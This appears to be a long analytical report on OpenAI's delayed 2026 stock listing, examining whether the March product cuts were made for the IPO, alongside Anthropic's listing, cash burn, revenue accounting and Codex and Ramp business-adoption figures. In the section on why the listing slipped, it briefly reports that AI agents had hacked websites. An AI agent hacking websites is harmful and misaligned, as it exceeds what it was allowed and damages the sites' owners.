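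OpenAI was nevertheless hiring for the listing. PYMNTS reported that by late January the company had recruited a chief accounting officer and a finance executive to oversee investor relations. CNBC reported in March that OpenAI was targeting the fourth quarter but that the timing could change.

OpenAI was raising private money at the same time. On 27 February it announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Friar later said it had raised $122 billion in March. These are almost certainly the same funding round. Press reports value OpenAI after the round at either $730 billion or $852 billion. The two figures differ by the $122 billion raised, because the lower one is investors' valuation of the company before the new money and the higher one includes it.

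About 90% of the round was already public two weeks before Simo told staff to drop side projects. Investors may have heard about the plan privately, but OpenAI did not have to close Sora before persuading them to invest.

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had filed a confidential S-1, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own filing. Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), an Associated Press article, notes that OpenAI had already removed two obstacles. In 2025 it had converted into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, although a non-profit still controlled it. In May it had defeated a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted to undo the conversion and remove Altman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

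### Why the listing slipped to 2027

The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, and its sources gave price as the main reason. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reports that advisers offered Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner for less. He called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter". A $1 trillion valuation was 17% higher than the one at which investors had bought in that spring.

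Earlier that month, Musk's SpaceX, which was also presenting itself to investors as an AI business, had carried out the largest listing in history. Its shares then fell from a high of $202 to $153. The advisers warned that individual investors were unlikely to show much enthusiasm for OpenAI in such a market.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, also thought 2026 was too soon. It considered mid- to late 2027 more realistic and judged Anthropic better prepared. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that she called the listing a milestone and "another fundraise", and said the money from March gave the company flexibility over the date.

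On 11 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that AI agents had hacked websites and that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic that week, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI might need to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", such as pausing development.

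The conflict is real because a public company's shareholders can sell as soon as they hear of a pause, and the falling price makes it harder to raise money. But safety can't be the whole explanation for the delay, because OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June because of the price. At most, the events of September removed the "or sooner" from Friar's forecast. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the fears deserved serious discussion but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. She wrote that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and still had a long wait before they could sell.

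### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months after Altman's interview, although its chief executive had also called for slower AI development. On 18 November 2026 it sold shares at $83 each, above its proposed range, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

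Anthropic's listing was the largest ever by initial proceeds. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, less than Anthropic. But the banks that ran the sale then used an option to sell extra shares, which brought SpaceX's total to $85.7 billion, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) explains.

Anthropic's IPO valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors bought the shares despite the weak market that had worried OpenAI's advisers in June.

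PitchBook had warned OpenAI in the second quarter that investors would judge the other companies against the figures of whichever listed first. Anthropic's figures were better. That quarter, its revenue overtook OpenAI's for the first time and it made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses widened sharply, Dina wrote. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the previous quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo, while Anthropic's more than doubled.

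Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that by early December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was struggling to complete the round. It had raised six times as much in March. The valuation was higher than the $1 trillion Altman had insisted on in June, but lower than Anthropic's.

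Friar had told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". Anthropic's listing may not affect when OpenAI lists, but it is more likely to affect the price of OpenAI's shares, since anyone considering them can now buy Anthropic's instead.

### What buyers of the shares would examine

Until OpenAI publishes its S-1, outsiders depend on leaks for most of what a buyer would want to check: its losses, its future obligations, the lawsuits against it and how the business works.

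#### Losses and cash

The most recent leaked figure for 2026 comes from The Information, which reported on 1 December that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash during the year, 80% more than the $25 billion it had planned in February (Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025.

A company's cash burn can differ from its loss. If a company pays $10 billion for equipment that will last five years, all the cash leaves in the first year, but its accounts usually spread the cost at $2 billion a year. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss without using any cash. OpenAI's loss for 2026 could therefore be well above or below $45 billion. Cash burn still helps investors estimate how soon the company will need more money. At $45 billion a year, the $122 billion from the spring would last about two years and eight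 months, or less if spending keeps rising. The $20 billion that OpenAI was seeking in December would add about five months.

Closing Sora would have done little to make OpenAI's accounts look better, if that was why executives did it. Sora's reported yearly loss was 0.8% of the expected cash burn, and OpenAI overspent its February plan by 55 times that loss.

#### Spending commitments

OpenAI has large contracts for chips and data centres, and it planned to spend $600 billion on compute by 2030. PitchBook put its revenue at about $2 billion a month in the second quarter. At that rate, the planned spending would equal 25 years of sales, so the plan works only if sales grow enormously. When an interviewer raised the earlier figure of $1.4 trillion in December 2025, Altman said it would be spent "over a very long period of time", according to Benzinga. He said revenue grew roughly in line with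 the amount of compute, and a little faster.

A buyer of shares would want to know how much OpenAI owes each year and what it would cost to cancel its contracts. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told the Associated Press that the company had few other sources of the "enormous capital" it needed. On this view, OpenAI needs the listing to pay for its contracts, despite what Friar says about flexibility. The two positions mainly concern different periods. OpenAI had enough cash to wait in August, but its largest payments are due late in the decade.

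#### Legal exposure

Closing Sora did nothing about the lawsuits over users' deaths, which concern conversations with ChatGPT.

Closing the app did limit another kind of risk by reducing the number of new copyright and safety complaints, which is of some help to a company preparing a prospectus. Axios overstated the effect when it wrote, the day after the announcement, that the closure "eliminates an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" ahead of a listing. People can still sue over videos made before the app closed, and developers could go on making new ones through the API until September. ChatGPT also still generates images, which can infringe copyright or humiliate someone just as a video can.

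Axios noted that the new strategy also had legal risks, because nobody had yet tested who is liable for what an agent does. OpenAI was replacing one uncertain liability with another, although agents at least had paying customers.

#### A business that investors can understand

Friar told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example by measuring revenue the way the market regulator would require. She thought a listing would also give the company credibility, because "people are checking your balance sheet".

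CNBC reported that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before the listing, and that a run of executive departures had made some of them nervous. In early 2026 the company had a chatbot, a coding agent, a video network, a shop, a browser and a robot arm, and it planned to add a speaker and erotica. Each needed its own forecast and explanation. On 8 December Brockman described OpenAI as a "very simple business" that obtains compute and resells it "at a positive margin".

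Serving a customer can bring in more than the chips cost to run while OpenAI as a whole loses money, because it also pays for research, training runs and unfinished data centres. Lichtenberg noted that Brockman did not address the cash burn when asked about it.

A simple account of the company could still be valuable. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 1% change in what investors will pay is worth $10 billion, about 27 times Sora's yearly loss. This is the best argument that the listing influenced the cuts, which could barely change OpenAI's finances but could change how investors saw the company. The argument is hard to test because OpenAI's shares were not on sale, so nobody can measure how much an unpopular video app lowered their price.

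### The evidence that the listing caused the cuts

The evidence varies a great deal in quality:

| Evidence | Sourced fact or reading? | Does it connect the cuts to the listing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was preparing a listing when it made the cuts | Fact, from anonymous sources | Only by date |
| The Journal on how executives viewed Sora | Reported as fact, no named source | Yes, for Sora |
| Axios on Sora's legal risk | Reporters' reading | Yes, by inference |
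| Investors' complaints about adult mode | Fact, from anonymous sources | No, they concerned OpenAI's reputation |
| Brockman's memo | Fact, from a document two outlets saw | Yes, but for projects after December |

#### The dates

In the CNBC story that described the new strategy, a source also spoke of a fourth-quarter listing. Within two weeks, OpenAI had announced the end of Sora and shelved adult mode.

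But OpenAI was also preparing a listing when it launched those projects. Reuters' report appeared about a week after the release of Atlas, two weeks after Altman promised erotica and a month after the Sora app came out. In January, the month of the bank talks, OpenAI opened the waiting list for ChatGPT Health. The planned listing alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI went from expanding to retreating. The listing could have become more pressing once the company had a target date, but Anthropic's gains among business customers also became more pressing that winter.

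#### The Journal's account

The Journal's article of 29 March has the most direct evidence. Jin and Toonkel, who spoke to people inside OpenAI, reported as fact that executives had begun to look more critically at Sora as the company tightened its spending before a listing.

The statement is narrower than many later summaries suggest. It concerns Sora, not adult mode or shopping, and explains only why executives took a closer look. The Journal still gave computing power as the main reason for the closure. The planned listing could have led OpenAI to review its spending without being the reason it chose to cut Sora.

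#### Reporters' readings

Axios went further, writing that OpenAI's flashy and unprofitable products were bound to be cut first before a possible listing, and that the company was betting it could "impress investors and save itself some compute". The article cites no source for the motive. The reporters follow the company and their interpretation is sensible, but it adds no information about what the executives were thinking.

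The Decoder made the connection less openly, through the order of its sentences. Its June article says that in late 2025 Friar had denied pursuing a listing and was focused on the company's finances, and that OpenAI "then cut side projects". A reader could easily take the cuts as a step towards the listing, though the article doesn't say so.

#### Investors on the record

By early December, no OpenAI investor appears to have said publicly that the company made the March cuts for the listing, or that they had asked for the cuts. The investors who objected to adult mode did so anonymously, and none of the accounts describes them mentioning a listing.

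SoftBank's investment in OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October, and its shares fell 13% in a day on news that the listing would be delayed. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese financial group Resona Holdings, is the closest thing to a named market source, though he was commenting on SoftBank. He explained that a listing would have put a visible market price on a large part of what SoftBank owns. His remarks show that shareholders cared about the date, but have no bearing on Sora.

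### Brockman's memo of 3 December

In a memo to staff on 3 December, nine months after the cuts, Brockman connected OpenAI's projects and revenue to the listing. He wrote that "we're going to become a public company" and that outsiders would pay increasing attention to its business figures. He told employees to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business" but to resist those that got in the way of the mission, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026).

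Brockman's memo called for considering a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He criticized "proxy metrics" such as the number of weekly users, because they "require a second step to turn into revenue". He wrote that most projects should aim for results in about six months, since "two years is an eternity in AI". The memo went out on the day the Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running below its target.

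#### How time-discounted revenue works

Brockman's new main measure, or "north star", was time-discounted revenue, the present value of a company's expected future revenue. Money that arrives later counts for less, partly because the company could have used it in the meantime and partly because it may never arrive. The present value of revenue expected in *t* years is that revenue divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the yearly discount rate.

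OpenAI has not published its discount rate, so the projects and rates in this illustration are invented:

| Project | Expected revenue | When | Value today at 20% a year | Value today at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | In six months | about $91 million | about $95 million |
| B | $130 million | In two years | about $90 million | about $107 million |

At a discount rate of 20%, the smaller, quicker project is worth slightly more, and project B would need to bring in more than $131 million to be the better choice. At 10%, B is clearly better. A higher rate means the company is less willing to wait for returns, and Brockman's remark about two years being an eternity suggests a high one.

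The measure counts sales but ignores costs. If project A used ten times as many chips as B, its score would stay the same. Brockman partly addressed this gap by adding that efficiency drives revenue, because the company can use the compute it saves to earn money. For a company short of chips, revenue per hour of chip time would still be a more direct guide.

He also allowed exceptions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), OpenAI would keep making long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs, and would invest most consistently in keeping its general reasoning models at the forefront. The company expected those models to be the most important basis of its revenue over the next two years. The exceptions make the rule less strict than it sounds, since a team could argue that almost any research improves the models.

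#### What the memo can tell us about March

Under the memo's revenue test, OpenAI would have ended Sora. The app's users spent about $4 million a year, too little to pass at any discount rate. OpenAI may already have been using the same test in the spring.

The memo gives a reason to doubt this. According to 凤凰网's account of Bloomberg's report, OpenAI would no longer treat the number of users as its most important measure. If it was changing the measure in December, revenue had not officially come first in March. Simo had already leaned toward revenue in her speech by emphasizing business customers and heavy users, but she had not told staff to rank every project by its sales.

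Between the March cuts and the memo, Simo had also left the product role, OpenAI had filed its S-1 and missed a revenue target, and Anthropic had completed its listing, two weeks before the memo. Any of these could have led Brockman to write it, even if nobody was thinking about shareholders when OpenAI closed Sora. The parts of the memo that reporters have quoted don't mention the March cuts. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence of a connection, because company leaders often present a new policy as the natural continuation of an old one.

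### The case against the listing as the main cause

When OpenAI announced the S-1, it said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It added that filing gave it the option of listing sooner.

Altman gave employees similar reasons in June. He wrote that he expected a listing "within the next year", but that "many things could cause it to be sooner or later in that range" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*). One was progress on AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, such progress might change technology and the world in surprising ways, and OpenAI might want to stay private while that happened. The need to pay for compute could lead it to list sooner.

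In the same message, he announced that employees would be able to sell shares at $687.69 each. Staff who hold valuable shares they can't sell often press a company to list, and a private sale relieves some of that pressure.

These statements deserve some scepticism. A company that hopes for a higher price has good reason to say it is in no hurry, and The Decoder suspected that Altman was waiting because Anthropic's growth figures looked better. OpenAI had also hired bankers, lawyers and finance staff, which is expensive for a company that might never list. Still, OpenAI could want to be ready while being unsure of the date, and Friar said in April, "I want us to be ready."

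OpenAI's actions after the delay are better evidence of why it dropped the side projects than its statements are. If it had dropped them mainly to look more focused for a listing in late 2026, some of the pressure should have eased once the date moved to 2027. It could have reopened Sora to the public or set a new date for adult mode, and still had time to repair any bad impression before the prospectus came out. It did neither. This is not conclusive, because 2027 was still close and a company can't easily rebuild a team it has broken up. But the cuts remained after the listing date moved, while the chip shortage and competition from Anthropic continued throughout the year.

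## Business sales after the refocus

OpenAI's sales to businesses grew fast between March and September 2026. But OpenAI did not catch up with Anthropic, and its sales growth nearly stopped in October.

### Codex users

After Simo's count of two million weekly Codex users in mid-March, OpenAI kept announcing new totals:

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | under 1 million | Codex |
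| Mid-March | over 2 million | Codex |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| About 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| Mid-October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives the June figure and adds that about 20% of those users were office workers rather than software developers. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* attributes the February and 12 July figures to Thibault Sottiaux. The later July total is in 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, the August total is in 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), and the September total is in 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The October figure is from 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记*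 (2026), which summarizes an article by Dan Shipper.

In July, OpenAI put Codex and ChatGPT Work into one app and began to report their users together, so the figures behind the table's apparent twentyfold rise since March count different groups of users. 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not explaining what a person had to do to count as active, or over what period. The 40 million may include long-time ChatGPT users who tried the new Work mode only once.

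Part of the July growth came from a promotion. At six million users, OpenAI suspended the five-hour usage limits on its main paid plans, and it gave out fresh usage allowances at each later milestone.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper on Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, has better evidence that Simo was getting the heavy users she wanted. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and Sarah Friar was one of the paper's reviewers, but the researchers had usage data that outsiders lack.

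### Business customers and their share of revenue

In June OpenAI had 2 million business customers, who brought in roughly 40% of its revenue, according to the Financial Times report that Goria summarized. The newspaper wrote that their share could reach 50% by the end of the year. By late September OpenAI counted 2.5 million business customers.

Nobody appears to have published a newer share of revenue, but other figures allow an estimate:

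1. By August, OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion and had grown 35% since the start of the quarter, according to CNBC figures in 虎嗅网's article. That puts it at about $30 billion at the end of June.
2. If businesses supplied 40% of that, their part was $12 billion.
3. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate, meaning its annualized revenue from business customers, doubled in the third quarter. That makes $24 billion at the end of September.
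4. The company's total was then about $50 billion, so the business share was about 48%.

On this estimate, OpenAI had almost reached 50% three months early. The rest of its revenue also grew 44%, from $18 billion to $26 billion, so businesses gained share during a good quarter for consumer sales. The estimate depends heavily on the June figure. If the true share in June was 35%, the September share would be 42%, while a June share of 45% would give 54%.

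### Market share in Ramp's index

Ramp's monthly count of paying businesses is the most regular outside measure of how OpenAI and Anthropic compare. By the autumn, Ramp covered more than 85,000 American businesses and used their receipts and invoices to identify what they bought. A business is counted if it makes a payment of any size that month. The count misses free use, purchases made outside Ramp and employees who use their own accounts for work.

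Ramp's customers are also keener on AI than most American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's finding that 55.9% of its businesses paid for AI in September with a US Census Bureau survey in which 19.8% of businesses had used it during two weeks in the spring. The figures cover different periods, and Ramp measures payment while the Census Bureau measures use. Measuring payment alone would probably make Ramp's figure the lower of the two, since many businesses use free tools.

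The edition of May 2026, which covers April, was the first to put Anthropic ahead:

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Old |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Old |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | New |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | New |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | New |

Both companies appeared to gain about seven points in May, but most of that came from a change in how Ramp identifies payments to each company. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that OpenAI had slipped by 0.1 points that month and Anthropic had risen by 2.5. Subtracting those changes from the May figures puts OpenAI at 39.6% and Anthropic at 38.5% in April under the new method. Anthropic may therefore have overtaken OpenAI in May, a month later than Ramp first reported.

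From May to October, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 3.8. OpenAI was no longer losing customers, as it had been in the spring, but it was further behind Anthropic in October than in May.

In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for some AI, while the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all the businesses, or half of those buying AI, must have paid both. A business that pays both can move most of its spending from one company to the other and still count as a customer of each.

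Customer counts are also a poor measure of sales because a few businesses do most of the buying. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The typical firm in that top group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. OpenAI could therefore miss its target if it lost a few dozen large customers, even though losing thousands of small ones might barely affect its revenue.

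### A $10 billion quarter and a $50 billion year

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarized. That shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion.

OpenAI's actual revenue was lower. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 50% more in the third, or about $10 billion. At that rate, it would take in only about $40 billion a year.

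As with OpenAI's two sales figures for 2025, fast growth accounts for the difference. The next table assumes that annualized revenue rose steadily from $30 billion to $50 billion during the quarter:

| Month | Revenue in the month | Same revenue for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| July | $2.8 billion | $33 billion |
| August | $3.3 billion | $40 billion |
| September | $3.9 billion | $47 billion |
| Whole quarter | $10 billion | |

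By the last day of September, sales in this example are running at almost $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.

OpenAI's method adds some guesswork because, according to Landymore, it combines the money from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on their recent use. A burst of use after a launch could therefore raise the annualized figure but end too soon to produce the projected sales. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini.

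Quarterly revenue can rise even when the annualized figure is flat. If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, the company will take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Without new growth, quarterly revenue would then stay at that level.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected that figure on 8 October. OpenAI's sales had not fallen; the higher figure counted revenue the way Anthropic does, because investors had asked for a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's.

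OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how they record sales made through partners such as cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. Both companies end up with $80. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service.

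OpenAI and Anthropic account for partner sales differently, and comparisons that ignore this make OpenAI look smaller than it is. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported $11.6 billion in revenue and OpenAI reported $6.7 billion. Applying Anthropic's method to OpenAI's September figure raised it by 40%. If partner sales made up the same share of OpenAI's revenue in the spring, the same adjustment would raise its second-quarter figure to about $9.4 billion. The accounting difference would then explain more than half of the gap, but Anthropic would still be ahead.

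### Why growth stopped in the autumn

The Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well it operated a computer. Companies that already pay both suppliers could move their coding work to Anthropic the same day if they agreed. But *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than expected in October and November. If Benedict Evans was right that casual users don't notice small differences between models, a disappointing model explains the consumer shortfall less well than the business one.

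Prices were also falling. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported in September that businesses were paying 41% less per token than in March. Kharazian found that prices fell another 21% in a single month in the autumn. After a 21% price cut, a supplier has to sell 27% more tokens to earn the same revenue.

Something like this seems to have happened to OpenAI. Ramp tracks weekly token purchases by a smaller group of businesses. Their total token spending rose 8.9% between late September and late October, but OpenAI's share of it fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. They therefore spent about 14% less on OpenAI's models while using about 27% more of its tokens.

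In the same weeks, Anthropic's share of the spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, which is consistent with customers leaving a bad model. But Ramp warns that its weekly group is not representative, so Kharazian's figures for the whole of October should be given more weight. Token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI that month and only 0.5% at Anthropic, which suggests that both companies had a slow month.

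The slowdown had started before October. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that spending by the heaviest buyers had peaked in July and that Anthropic's growth in dollars had stalled too. Kharazian found that total spending reached a new high in October, but only by 1.65%. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending he could classify, and their spending was still below its summer peak. Customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but a chatbot that answers delivery questions can run on a cheap model.

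Forlini also mentions competition from Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo. Neon came out in late November and Ergo in early December, so neither can explain a stall that began in October. OpenAI probably lost some sales because of GPT-6.2, but lower prices and more cautious engineering departments would have slowed its growth even with a better model.

### How much did the March decision contribute?

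Codex's user growth did not visibly speed up after the refocus. Weekly users had quadrupled in roughly the two months before the refocus, and they grew two and a half times over the next eleven weeks. Percentage growth usually slows as a product gets bigger, so this doesn't prove that the cuts had no effect.

The biggest jump came in July. On 9 July OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 model, the merged ChatGPT app and ChatGPT Work, and within days it relaxed the usage limits. The merger was a direct result of the refocus, and Sottiaux had said that it gained resources from closed projects, but a new model would probably have come out anyway. User counts and revenue don't show how much of the jump came from the merger and how much from the model.

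Demand for coding agents was rising across the market. Claude Code's annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网, so some of Codex's growth would have come even if OpenAI had not changed its strategy.

The chips freed from Sora were also few compared with those OpenAI was adding. Running the app took perhaps 0.03 gigawatts, going by the rough estimate from its reported losses. OpenAI's compute grew by about 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, so every eight or nine days the company added as much capacity as the app was using. Cancelling the next video model's training run may have saved more, and even a small amount of capacity could have been useful while OpenAI was launching GPT-5.5 in April. But by the autumn, Sora's old chips cannot have made much difference to sales.

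The best evidence for the refocus is that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, while the rest of its revenue grew by an estimated 44%. Both sides of the company had access to the same new models and data centres, so those alone don't explain the difference. Faster growth in business revenue is what OpenAI would expect after moving its best people and its attention to business products. But businesses also had more use for agents that year than other customers did, and might have increased their spending faster than consumers even without the refocus.

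Elon Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI, offers a partial comparison because it kept its video generator. In October, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's index paid for its products, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, the fastest growth of any AI company in the index. Keeping video evidently did not stop it from winning business customers. However, Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an "immense compute advantage", so it may never have had to choose between video and code as OpenAI did.
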